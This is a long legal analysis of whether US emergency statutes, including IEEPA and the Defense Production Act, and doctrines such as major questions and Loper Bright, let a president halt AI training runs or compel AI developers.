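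| Chips | New imports, and machines that a foreign company still owns | The developer may own its existing chips outright |
| Staff | Perhaps a foreign employee's pay or shares | Other employees can do the work |
| Investors | Their shares, dividends and new investments | A shareholder normally owns part of the company, not its computers |

The government's easiest case would be restricting which foreign customers a developer can serve. The Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. Under a similar rule, a president could try to stop an American developer from serving users in a named country. This could cost the developer substantial revenue without interrupting its research.

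The hardest question is whether a foreign investor's stake in a developer brings the developer's own property under the statute. The phrase "any interest" sets no minimum share, so the government could argue that a foreign fund with 5% of a developer has an interest in everything the developer owns. The developer would answer that the fund owns shares in the company, which itself owns the chips and models. It could add that almost every large listed company has some foreign shareholders, so the government's reading would turn a law about foreign threats into a general power over American business. The developer's reading is more convincing for a small, passive investment, although the word "any" makes the outcome uncertain.

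The government's case improves if a foreigner has a legal claim on something the training run needs. A foreign fund might own the data centre, hold the chips as security for a loan, or have a contractual right to a copy of the weights. IEEPA covers the "use" of such property as well as its sale. An order that forbade a developer to use a foreign-owned data centre could stop a run until the developer found other computers, which might take months. A lawyer therefore needs to know who has a claim on the buildings, chips, data and weights before deciding whether IEEPA applies.

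### The exemption for information

IEEPA exempts some subjects from the president's powers even where there is an obvious foreign interest. The most important exemption for AI is the Berman Amendment, under which the president may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added it in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries and restricted payments for informational materials from Cuba. In 1994 Congress extended it to materials in any format and added compact discs and CD-ROMs to its list of examples, which also includes publications, films, photographs and news feeds.

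The TikTok cases tested this exemption against a president's order. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was based in Beijing, so the foreign interest was clear. In August 2020 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list prohibited transactions with ByteDance and its subsidiaries. He said China could use the app to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda. Commerce told app stores to drop TikTok from September 27, and hosting and other internet companies to stop serving it from November 12. The rules formally applied only to dealings between businesses, but together they would have shut the app down in the United States.

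Nichols suspended the app-store ban on the day it was due to begin. Beetlestone suspended all the restrictions on October 30, in a suit by three people who made videos for the app, and Nichols did the same on December 7. Both found that the restrictions probably violated the Berman Amendment, but for different reasons.

Beetlestone focused on the effect of the restrictions, which would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with one another and with over 600 million users abroad. She considered it irrelevant that the government had targeted business transactions, because Congress had added the word "indirectly" to prevent this kind of argument.

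Nichols looked at the government's stated goals. If officials close a newspaper because it smuggles drugs along with its papers, they might not be regulating news, even though they stop it. If they close it to keep out Russian propaganda, they are regulating news, even if they do it by forbidding banks and ink suppliers to deal with the paper. The documents behind the TikTok order listed propaganda as a target, along with user data that included text, images and video. The exemption therefore applied even though the government described its method as a ban on commercial services.

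Nichols also found that Commerce had probably acted arbitrarily by ignoring an obvious alternative. The government was negotiating a sale of TikTok's American business, and the department's own memorandum indicated that a complete sale could remove the danger. Yet the ban would have taken effect even after a sale. An agency that halted an AI project over fears of theft could make the same mistake if it never considered whether better security would be enough.

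The two tests could lead to different results for an AI model already in use. If a president cut off foreign users to stop them from obtaining instructions for a biological weapon, his goal would be to control information, and the order would be hard to defend under either test. If he cut them off because they were using the model to break into computer networks, he could argue under Nichols's test that he was targeting the attacks. Under Beetlestone's test, the order might still fail because of how much ordinary information it blocked. Both rulings were preliminary decisions by district judges, so another court could use either test or neither.

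The exemption gives much less protection to a training run. It covers imports and exports, and a developer training a model inside the country is not yet sending information anywhere. The developer could argue that halting the run indirectly prevents the future export of the model's answers, but a court would probably find that connection too remote. In *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), a man who wanted to go to Cuba to import political posters challenged limits on travel there, and an appeals court upheld the limits. The court accepted the Treasury's view that travel was too loosely connected to the import of the posters.

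#### Are weights and outputs "informational materials"?

According to the Harvard Law Review, a model and its outputs both arguably qualify for the Berman Amendment's exemption. The company Legion Legaltech made this argument in a lawsuit on June 23, 2026, challenging the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models. But that order is an awkward test of the exemption because Commerce issued it under export-control law, which has no equivalent provision.

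Weights are a file of numbers that a developer can copy to a disk or send over the internet, so they fit a statute that protects information in any format and mentions CD-ROMs. The government would reply that people run weights to get work done, as they would use a machine, rather than read them like a book. The developer's argument is strongest for weights it has published for anyone to download, since everyone receives the same file, and weaker for weights it keeps secret.

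A model's written answer is plainly information, but it may fall outside the statute's exemption for informational materials because it does not exist until a user asks for it. A Treasury rule excludes from the exemption materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), an appeals court accepted the rule and read it as separating mass-produced materials from those made to one buyer's specifications. An answer to a user's question seems closer to material made to one buyer's specifications.

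The developer still has two replies. Beetlestone asked whether the restrictions threatened the broad exchange of information that Congress wanted to protect, and avoided the question of when a TikTok video comes into existence. A ban on an AI service with millions of foreign users might threaten that exchange even if each answer has only one reader. Nichols rejected the Treasury rule more directly, because officials could use a ban on services such as marketing to control information indirectly. The government's best precedents on this exemption, *Amirnazmi* and *Walsh*, are also less secure than they were, because the appeals courts in those cases deferred to the Treasury's reading of the law, and judges have not had to do that since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*.

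A separate exemption covers personal communications that do not involve "a transfer of anything of value". Nichols held that TikTok's profit from carrying messages was not such a transfer, because the value had to pass between the people communicating. That reasoning would help an AI service less, because a subscriber who pays to talk to a chatbot is paying the company that supplies the replies. A court also might not regard the conversation as personal communication.

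The Berman Amendment's exemption also does not cover exports that the government already restricts under certain export-control provisions. Commerce planned a rule that would put model weights on its control list, but rescinded it in May 2025. A president who wanted to use IEEPA to block exports of weights might try to restore such a control first, so that the exemption no longer applied. But he would then need IEEPA much less, because the export controls would already let him refuse a licence.

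## How courts read broad emergency statutes: major questions and Loper Bright

IEEPA at least names the powers to prohibit and to license. Other statutes a president might cite are vaguer, and let an official do what is "necessary" or "appropriate" for a large goal such as public health or national defense. The Supreme Court reads such statutes under two rules. The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress for very large powers, and *Loper Bright* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Both rules help a developer who disputes what a law means, but they help much less when the dispute is about whether a model is dangerous.

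### The cases behind the doctrine

Between 2021 and 2023 the Court ruled against the government in four cases about old, broadly worded statutes, even though the government's reading of the words was at least possible in each.

| Case | Words in the statute | Power the government claimed | What troubled the Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | A ban on evictions in most of the country | No earlier rule under the statute came close to this size |
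| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Vaccination or testing for 84 million workers | A workplace regulator was making public health policy |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | A nationwide move away from coal power | The agency relied on a little-used provision |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" student-aid rules | Cancelling $430 billion of student loans | Earlier waivers were far smaller |

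The eviction case suggests that limiting a halt to 90 days may not save it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had limited its final eviction ban to about two months, and the Court still found the power too broad to rest on the statute's general wording. The Court judged the size of the ban partly by the nearly $50 billion Congress had set aside for rent assistance. It also noted that the statute went on to list measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, which have little in common with housing policy.

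In the workplace case, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had relied on its power to issue emergency standards when workers face grave danger. Without denying that COVID-19 was dangerous, the Court objected that people faced the same danger at home, at school and at sporting events, so the risk was not specifically occupational. It added that OSHA could regulate jobs that carried a special risk, such as research with the virus. For the same reason, an AI order confined to one demonstrably hazardous kind of work would probably fare better than a rule for the whole industry.

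Developers can use failed AI bills in their favour under *West Virginia*, the power plant case. Under *Youngstown*, such bills are weak evidence that Congress has refused a power. In *West Virginia*, however, the Court counted it against the Environmental Protection Agency that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme. If Congress keeps rejecting a licensing system for AI, courts will be more suspicious of a president who claims that an old statute authorises one.

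The loan case is the closest of the four to an AI order because it involved an emergency statute. The government argued that the whole point of the 2003 law was to give the education secretary discretion to deal with unforeseen emergencies. Six justices disagreed, holding that "modify" permitted only modest changes and that a programme of this size needed clear authorization.

### What counts as major, and what counts as clear

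Lower courts have struggled to tell when the major questions doctrine applies. *"Major" Challenges for Lower Courts* (Schmoyer, 2024) lists disputes over a terrorist watchlist, a licence for a temporary nuclear waste store and a minimum wage for federal contractors. Justice Gorsuch suggested in 2022 that either political significance or private costs in the billions of dollars might be enough on its own. On a stricter view, the claimed power must also be new and transform the official's role.

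A ban on all training runs above a certain size would probably raise a major question on either view, if nobody had used the statute that way before. An order delaying a single run at a single company is harder to classify. The government would call it a small, targeted measure, and the company would answer that the same power would let a president stop every run by letter.

If the question is major, the court looks for clear authorization, but the statute does not have to name the exact measure. In *Biden v. Missouri*, decided the same day the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's rule, the Court allowed a vaccination requirement for millions of health workers, although the statute referred only generally to health and safety in medical facilities. The health department had long set conditions for preventing infection in those facilities, so the requirement fitted its usual work.

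Justice Kavanaugh drew four considerations from the earlier cases in his dissent in the tariff case:

- whether the executive has suddenly found a large power in an old statute
- how earlier administrations read the statute
- whether the action fits the official's usual job and expertise
- whether the wording is obscure or tucked away in a minor provision

He thought all four favoured the president's tariffs. Gorsuch thought three of the four went against them. They disagreed, for example, about whether President Nixon's tariffs counted as a precedent or an oddity. Two judges who accept the same test can therefore reach opposite answers, so a developer has reason to be wary of any confident prediction based on it.

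### How the justices divided in the tariff case

Six Supreme Court justices rejected the tariffs, but only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine.

Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine. He said that the government had already lost this argument in the student loan case, and he repeated Justice Jackson's warning from *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He reasoned that a statute may deal with an enormous problem without granting every power that might help to solve it. He also refused an exemption for foreign affairs, but his reason was specific to tariffs, because the power to impose them in peacetime belongs to Congress alone. He left open how courts should treat powers that the president and Congress share.

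Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed about what the doctrine is. Barrett sees it as part of reading a statute in the ordinary way. She had earlier given the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. Most people would not take this as permission for two days at an amusement park and a night in a hotel. In her view, a sensible reader likewise expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself, though less obvious clues can show that it has delegated one.

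Gorsuch considers the major questions doctrine a separate rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power, even against a natural reading of the words. He compared officials to agents acting for an owner. In an 1841 English case, the court held that a mine manager who borrowed money on the owners' credit to deal with a sudden emergency had needed express authority to do so. Gorsuch also argued that a mistake in the president's favour is hard to correct, because a president can veto any bill that would take the power back.

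This disagreement could decide an AI case. If the most natural reading of a statute authorized an order banning AI training, but the statute never addressed anything like such a ban, Barrett might uphold the order and Gorsuch might strike it down.

Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson found the major questions doctrine unnecessary. Kagan extended Roberts's point about IEEPA's verbs by counting 99 actions that the key provision allows, 98 of which plainly raise no revenue. According to Lawfare, she objects to the doctrine because it lets judges take away flexibility that Congress often gives the executive on purpose, since Congress cannot foresee every problem.

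The three dissenters (Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito) support the major questions doctrine in domestic cases but would not apply it to foreign affairs. Kavanaugh argued that Congress deliberately writes in broad terms on national security. His main example was *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court held that a general authorization to use force after the September 11 attacks allowed the military to detain an enemy fighter, even though the authorization never mentioned detention.

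Gorsuch replied that detaining fighters is part of waging war, where the president has constitutional powers of his own. He accepted that the major questions doctrine may apply with less force when those powers overlap with Congress's, but thought that an exception for anything touching foreign affairs would have no obvious limit. The Court had already applied the doctrine in cases about climate change and COVID-19, which both crossed borders. An AI developer could similarly argue that competition with China over AI doesn't exempt an order from the doctrine.

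#### Why three votes leave the question open

When a majority of the Court agrees on a result but not on the reasons, lower courts normally follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result, under *Marks v. United States* (1977). Kavanaugh doubted that Roberts's account of the major questions doctrine would be binding under *Marks*. He counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs: the three dissenters and the three who do not recognize it.

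Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would apply the major questions doctrine to a domestic order. The dissenters in the tariff case presumably would too, since Kavanaugh, one of them, described himself as a strong supporter of it. All six were in the majority that applied it to an emergency statute in the student loan case. The claim that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies therefore has much firmer support in domestic cases than the three votes in the tariff case suggest.

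An AI order will usually have both domestic and foreign elements. The government will describe it as protection against foreign rivals and spies, and the developer will describe it as a ban on domestic research. The dissenters' votes may depend on which description they accept. The government could have trouble keeping Thomas's vote, because he believes Congress cannot delegate, even in the clearest words, the power to make rules that deprive people of life, liberty or property. He exempted tariffs from this limit because he considers importing a privilege. A rule that fined an American company for using its own computers looks more like one he would forbid, though no other justice joined his opinion.

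### How scholars read the result

Amar and Mazzone (2026) think the justices' argument over the major questions doctrine may be the most lasting part of the tariff ruling, as they write in *The Future of the "Major Questions Doctrine" and Executive Power*. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, in the California Law Review, describes a conservative majority that split over the doctrine.

Ronald Levin concludes in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* that the doctrine now matters less than it seemed to. Roberts gave no sign that he would have decided anything differently without it, and Levin regards Barrett's support as nominal because she equates the doctrine with ordinary interpretation. His conclusion is persuasive about the tariff case, where the doctrine and ordinary interpretation led to the same result. It is less reassuring for a government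 relying on a statute that better supports its action, because the doctrine makes a difference only when the ordinary reading favours the executive. The tariff case did not show how Kagan's group or Barrett would rule in that situation.

In Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky counts at least five justices, and plausibly eight, who use the major questions doctrine to find a statute's best meaning without demanding a specially clear statement. Five is a fair estimate, though it relies on inferring Roberts's view from his choice of quotations. Eight is doubtful, because it includes the dissenters, and Kavanaugh called the doctrine a "thumb on the scale" and distinguished it from routine interpretation. Sarinsky also counts at least five votes for the stricter view of when the doctrine applies, but three of them come from justices who seem to reject the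 doctrine altogether. He expects future cases to depend more on their facts than on judicial philosophy, which is easier to accept.

### Does the doctrine bind a president?

Most of the early cases concerned agencies, so the government could argue that an order signed by the president is different. Appeals courts split over that argument in cases about President Biden's vaccination order for federal contractors.

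The Eleventh Circuit applied the major questions doctrine to the president's order in *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022). The Fifth Circuit agreed that the doctrine covers presidential authority, as reported in the ABA Journal's *'Major questions' doctrine applies to presidential authority, 5th Circuit says*. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). According to the ABA Journal, the court reasoned that the doctrine grew out of distrust of agencies, which voters cannot remove, whereas a president is politically accountable. The court also held that the order would have satisfied the doctrine because it did not transform the president's power over procurement. JD Supra noted that the ruling conflicted with those of the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits. The Ninth Circuit later vacated its decision as moot after the president withdrew the mandate, so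 it is no longer binding precedent even in that circuit.

The case for exempting presidents has weakened since then. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine to a president in the tariff case. Kavanaugh did not ask for a general presidential exemption either, and tested the tariffs against the same four considerations he would use for an agency. No majority has settled the point, but a government lawyer would be unwise to rely on the president's signature to avoid the doctrine. An exemption would also help little in many AI cases, because the president would typically tell the Commerce Department or another agency to write and enforce the rules.

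A developer can also win without the major questions doctrine. In *State of Nebraska v. Julie A. Su*, the Ninth Circuit held that the doctrine did not apply to a presidential order raising contractors' minimum wage, but still ruled against the order because the procurement statute's statement of purpose did not by itself authorize the president to set wages. The same reasoning could defeat an AI order that relies on a statute's preamble.

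### What Loper Bright changed

For forty years, judges reviewing an agency's reading of a statute followed *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). They first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If it had not, they accepted the agency's answer as long as it was reasonable, even if they would have chosen another. Gorsuch has described *Chevron* as nearly the opposite of the major questions doctrine, because it let unclear wording favour the executive.

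*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Herring fishers had challenged a federal rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch. The statute let the government require observers on their boats but did not clearly say who had to pay. The lower courts had deferred to the agency. The Supreme Court held that they should have decided the question themselves, because the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law".

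An agency's view can still persuade a judge, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute, has held it consistently, and bases it on expertise. A new theory about AI under a 1950 statute would be weak on the first two factors.

The Court left an important exception for statutes that give an agency discretion, for example by letting it define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides where the discretion ends and checks that the agency has reasoned sensibly within it. Emergency statutes often contain such language. In the tariff case, Roberts contrasted IEEPA with a trade law that lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports. A government lawyer should look for a phrase like that first. The major questions doctrine may still limit its reach, since a judge can doubt that Congress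 meant to leave a major decision to anyone's discretion.

*Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, under which the president is not an agency. That probably makes little difference when the question is what a statute means. In the tariff case, Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Barrett, disclaimed any special competence in economics or foreign affairs, but all six justices in the majority interpreted the statute without deferring to the president.

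### The meaning of a word, the facts and a forecast

*Loper Bright* does not require judges to substitute their own views on AI risk for the government's. A dispute over an emergency order can involve three kinds of question, and courts give the government different latitude on each.

Judges decide what the words in a statute mean, including whether "materials" covers a file of model weights. The government's classification of the file as dangerous does not give its reading of the word extra weight.

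Courts defer more to an agency's factual judgment about danger than to its reading of a statute. Suppose an agency tests a model and finds that it can break into hospital networks. Under the APA, a court asks whether the agency had evidence, considered the obvious objections and explained its conclusion. It does not rerun the tests. An agency can still lose, as the Commerce Department did when it ignored a possible sale of TikTok. The agency in this example would risk losing if it relied on a test of a different model or left out contrary results.

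Courts are most reluctant to second-guess government predictions that involve national security or new science. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), which concerned nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which concerned a worker refused a security clearance, the Court thought people outside the agency were poorly placed to judge whether someone might leak secrets. A forecast that an unfinished AI model will help a hostile state design weapons involves uncertainty about both science and national security.

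Even so, deference has limits. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court deferred to the government's prediction that training a terrorist group in peaceful methods could still help it do harm, but it did not defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment.

The government benefits greatly from presenting a question about what a statute means as a forecast. It might say that the president has found AI training to be a matter of national defense, and that no judge should second-guess that finding. One test is to imagine that the danger were twice as great. If that would not change whether the statute lets the president ban training, the dispute is about law, and the judge should decide it.

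### A test sentence: "national defense" and a compute threshold

The Justice Department might write in a brief, "The president may prohibit training above a compute threshold because the statute says 'national defense'." Compute here means the number of calculations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order set one of its reporting thresholds at 10²⁶ operations.

The sentence combines several claims. The government could probably win on the claim that training large models affects national defense, which is partly a question of meaning and partly one of fact. A court would also give the government considerable room on the claim that models above the threshold are especially dangerous, which is a factual judgment and a forecast. The weak part is the word "because", since the phrase "national defense" describes a reason for acting but does not establish what the president may do.

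The government's best argument would rely less on the phrase "national defense" and more on whatever power the statute grants alongside it. Congress chose open wording because it could not know what the next threat would be, and limiting "national defense" to what it meant in 1950 would defeat that choice. Even Gorsuch should apply the major questions doctrine with less force here, because the president shares responsibility for defending the country, whereas tariffs belong to Congress alone in peacetime. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson have read broad emergency laws generously before, including in the student loan case. Combined with the approach to national security taken by the dissenters in the tariff case, this could give the government six votes.

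The developer would answer that danger, however great, cannot give the president a power the statute leaves out. Authority to buy, allocate or prioritize things for national defense does not imply authority to forbid a private company to make something. When Congress wanted private companies to get permission before working with a dangerous technology, it said so plainly in the Atomic Energy Act, which requires licences for nuclear reactors. Civilian research also falls under Congress's commerce power, and *Youngstown* shows that calling something vital to defense does not bring it under the president's power as commander in chief.

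The developer should argue first from ordinary statutory interpretation, as Kagan's group did in rejecting the tariffs, and use the major questions doctrine as a second argument for the other justices. If the statute contains only the sentence in the brief, the developer has the better case. The case would be much closer if the statute also let the president "prohibit" activities or take any action he "deems necessary", because the ordinary reading might then favour the president and the outcome could depend on the major questions doctrine.

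If the court did find a power to prohibit, the developer would have a harder time challenging the 10²⁶ threshold. It could show that some small models are more dangerous than some large ones, or that better training methods had made the threshold out of date, but an imperfect threshold can still be lawful. The government would mainly need to explain why it chose that threshold, what evidence it had, and why testing individual models would not have been enough.

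## Compelling AI companies under the Defense Production Act

A president who wanted to treat AI research as a matter of "national defense" would probably cite the DPA, which grants powers tied to that phrase. Congress passed the Act so the government could get what it needed from industry during the Korean War. The Act is a reasonable basis for demanding a product or a report from a developer, but a weak one for ordering the developer to stop work.

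### The main powers expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them

The Act's main powers were due to end on September 30, 2026, but a section of a stopgap spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended them to December 11. President Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). On October 8, after the original end date, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries under the Act.

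At the end of November, Congress had still not passed the next stopgap funding bill. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that the most likely outcome was another stopgap lasting until February or March. Congress could again extend the DPA in the same bill, but it does not have to.

The Act would authorize an order signed before it expires, at least at first. A 90-day halt on training signed on December 5 would run until March 5, twelve weeks past the Act's current end date. The Act preserves contracts and other obligations made before it expires, so the government could probably still enforce a defense contract that a developer had already accepted. A bare prohibition on training is harder to describe as such an obligation, and the developer would argue that it ended with the Act. After a lapse, the president could not use the Act's main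 powers to issue a new order.

Lapses in the Defense Production Act are rare. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, one in late 2025 and one from October 1990 to August 1991. During the earlier lapse, which covered the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used other procurement statutes to give military orders priority. Those statutes help the armed forces buy goods and would not support a ban on research.

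Congress may also change the powers when it renews them. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but limit the president's use of the priority and allocation powers to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. A lawyer should therefore check both the Act's end date and the wording in force on the day of the order.

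### Three powers and their tests

The first two powers below come from one sentence of the U.S. Code. The information power is in a separate part of the Act.

- **Priority.** The president may require a company to perform a contract ahead of its other work if he "deems" this necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. He may also make a company accept such a contract if he finds it capable of doing the work. Employment contracts are excluded.
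- **Allocation.** He may allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he deems necessary or appropriate for the same purpose.
- **Information.** He may demand information from anyone if it is necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, for administering or enforcing the Act.

The priority power does not cover employment contracts. The government might compel a developer to accept an order for safety work, but it could not use this power to compel a particular engineer to stay and do the work.

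The Act defines "national defense" broadly, covering programmes for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection or restoration of critical infrastructure, along with some aid to foreign countries. An order to obtain a model that finds security flaws in power-grid software would easily fit this definition. An order aimed at a model that could attack the grid might also fit, but the government would still need a power that covered such an order.

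The president must make two extra findings before using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting normal civilian supply enough to cause appreciable hardship. The statute requires these findings only for control of the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for using the priority and allocation powers generally. The president would therefore need them for a national scheme deciding who may buy AI chips, but not for an order to one developer for one model.

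It is less clear whether the findings about a "material" would apply to rationing cloud computing. The government could argue that they do not, because cloud computing is a service. The developer could answer that the Act defines materials to include services ancillary to the use of a product, and that renting out a chip by the hour is such a service. The reform bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit such controls to a year, plus one extension of up to 180 days.

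### Demanding reports on training runs and safety tests

President Biden used the information power in his October 2023 order on AI. Companies developing models above the order's size thresholds had to report their training activities, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

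Republicans called Biden's use of the Act overreach. The legal objection was that Congress had written the Act to secure supplies, and Biden was using it to supervise the safety of a commercial product. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule, and no court ruled on whether the requirement was lawful.

A new reporting requirement would still be the easiest of the likely demands to defend. The government has long used the information power to survey what industries can produce, and it can plausibly say it needs to know which models exist before it places defense orders for them. A request for a list of models and their capabilities looks like such a survey. The argument weakens as the questions move away from supply, and a demand for weekly accounts of a lab's safety decisions looks more like regulation.

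The power also covers only information. The government could use it to make a developer hand over test results, but it is not clear that the government could use it to make the developer run a new test or wait for approval before continuing. An official who wanted to halt a dangerous project might use it first to collect evidence to support a later order.

### Putting government work first

The government uses the priority power more than any other power under the Act. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes that this power already covers software and IT services, and compares using it on an AI company to jumping the queue. A developer without enough computing power for all its customers would have to answer the military's requests first.

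If the government ordered a service that a developer already sold, on the developer's usual terms, the developer could dispute details such as the delivery date but would have little chance of defeating the order. The case would be harder if the government ordered something the developer had chosen not to sell.

### Demanding a model without its usual restrictions

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth met Dario Amodei and threatened to invoke the DPA unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to these limits, but in January Hegseth had ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

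Rozenshtein distinguished two demands that Hegseth might have been making. The Pentagon might want either the same model under a contract without the restrictions, or for Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused.

Much then depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. If the dispute were over contract terms, the government would say that it wanted the same model with the same weights, while Anthropic would say that its restrictions were part of the service and that it sold an unrestricted Claude to nobody. Commerce Department rules let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But Rozenshtein notes that these protections apply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", so the government could remove them and argue from the statute alone.

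The statute is unclear on whether the government can make a company supply something new. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that agencies including the Department of Homeland Security believe it can. Baker disagreed, arguing that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. Charlie Bullock, a co-author of the LawAI survey, thought neither side had "a slam dunk" in the dispute over contract terms. Rozenshtein thought the allocation power arguably favoured the government, because it lets the president set conditions.

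That seems right for the contract terms, though only narrowly. The words "upon such conditions" are broad, but they describe how the president allocates a service, and a developer can argue that they do not let him change the service itself. The major questions doctrine, discussed in the last section, would also help the developer if the government claimed a general power to dictate the terms of every AI contract.

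Forced retraining would be much harder to defend. Engineers would have to do substantial work, and the result would look like a new product. The government could point out that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure, so the government would have a stronger basis under the DPA. Retraining would also raise a free speech claim that the New York case did not settle.

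Hegseth did not carry out the DPA threat when the deadline passed, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. Rozenshtein had pointed out that this label contradicted a DPA order, which would have treated Anthropic's technology as essential to defense. The threat may still have been useful to the Pentagon, because a company that cannot predict how a court will rule has a reason to settle. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

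### Stopping a training run or denying it compute

The main provision of the DPA lets the president require companies to accept contracts, perform them ahead of other work, and allocate their resources. It has no equivalent of IEEPA's word "prohibit." A direction order therefore fits the Act fairly well, because the government is trying to obtain something, but a halt order fits it badly.

A government lawyer defending a halt would rely on the word "allocate". Commerce Department rules allow a set-aside, which reserves capacity for defense orders, and an allotment, which caps how much of something may go to a particular use. They also allow a directive, which can make a company stop producing an item or stop using certain materials, services or facilities. On their own, these rules would seem to let Commerce bar cloud companies from supplying computing power for training runs above a certain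 size.

But an agency cannot use a rule to give itself a power that the statute does not grant, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide what "allocate" means. In ordinary English it means sharing something out, as the government did when it divided aluminium and copper between military and civilian production during the Korean War. An order that leaves a data centre idle does not share anything out. Commerce's own policy also limits allocation to cases where priority orders cannot meet defense needs, or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to normal supply.

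The government could answer that the president may allocate "to such extent" as he deems necessary, and that the extent may be zero. This argument is much stronger when someone else needs the chips. If the military urgently needed computing power to find and repair flaws in the software that runs the power grid, and could not buy enough, the Commerce Department might divert chips that a developer was renting, which would stop the developer's training run.

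A court could test whether such a shortage was real by asking which defense program had requested the chips, how many it needed, and why it could not rent them. If the program could use only a tenth of the chips, the developer would have good evidence that the order was meant to stop its research. The government could also try to stop the research by placing a priority order large enough to fill a developer's computers for 90 days, but it would have to pay for the work with money Congress had appropriated.

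The Act also forbids people to hoard materials that the president has designated as scarce. A president could designate AI chips, as President Trump did masks and other medical supplies in 2020. However, the ban covers stocks beyond the reasonable demands of a business, and chips that a developer uses every day don't fit that description well.

A general ban on large training runs would probably fail under the ordinary meaning of the DPA's text. If a judge found the text unclear, the history of its use would also weigh against the government. Rozenshtein reports Baker's finding that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, though both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. This record does not establish a practice of stopping private research.

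### Court review, penalties and protection for companies that comply

The DPA reduces the procedures an agency must follow but leaves judicial review available. It exempts regulations issued under it from sections 551 to 559 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which contain the Administrative Procedure Act's (APA) procedures for making rules and holding hearings. The exemption does not cover the APA's judicial review provisions, in sections 701 to 706. A developer could therefore use the APA to challenge an allocation order from the Commerce Department. If the president issued the order himself, the developer would need an ultra vires or constitutional claim.

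The Act has its own rule on public comment, in the U.S. Code's *Public participation in rulemaking* (2016). An agency must normally allow at least 30 days for comments on a regulation, but it can waive this requirement for a temporary regulation if urgent and compelling circumstances make the delay impracticable. The comment period would therefore rarely stop an emergency order from taking effect immediately.

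The government's best argument against review under the APA is that the Defense Production Act lets the president act as he "deems" necessary. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a statute let the director of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever he deemed it necessary or advisable for the country. The Supreme Court held that courts had no standard for reviewing such a decision under the APA, though the employee could still bring constitutional claims. A court might likewise refuse to decide whether the national defense needed a developer's model. It would have less reason to avoid deciding whether a ban on training is an "allocation", because the president has no discretion over what that word means.

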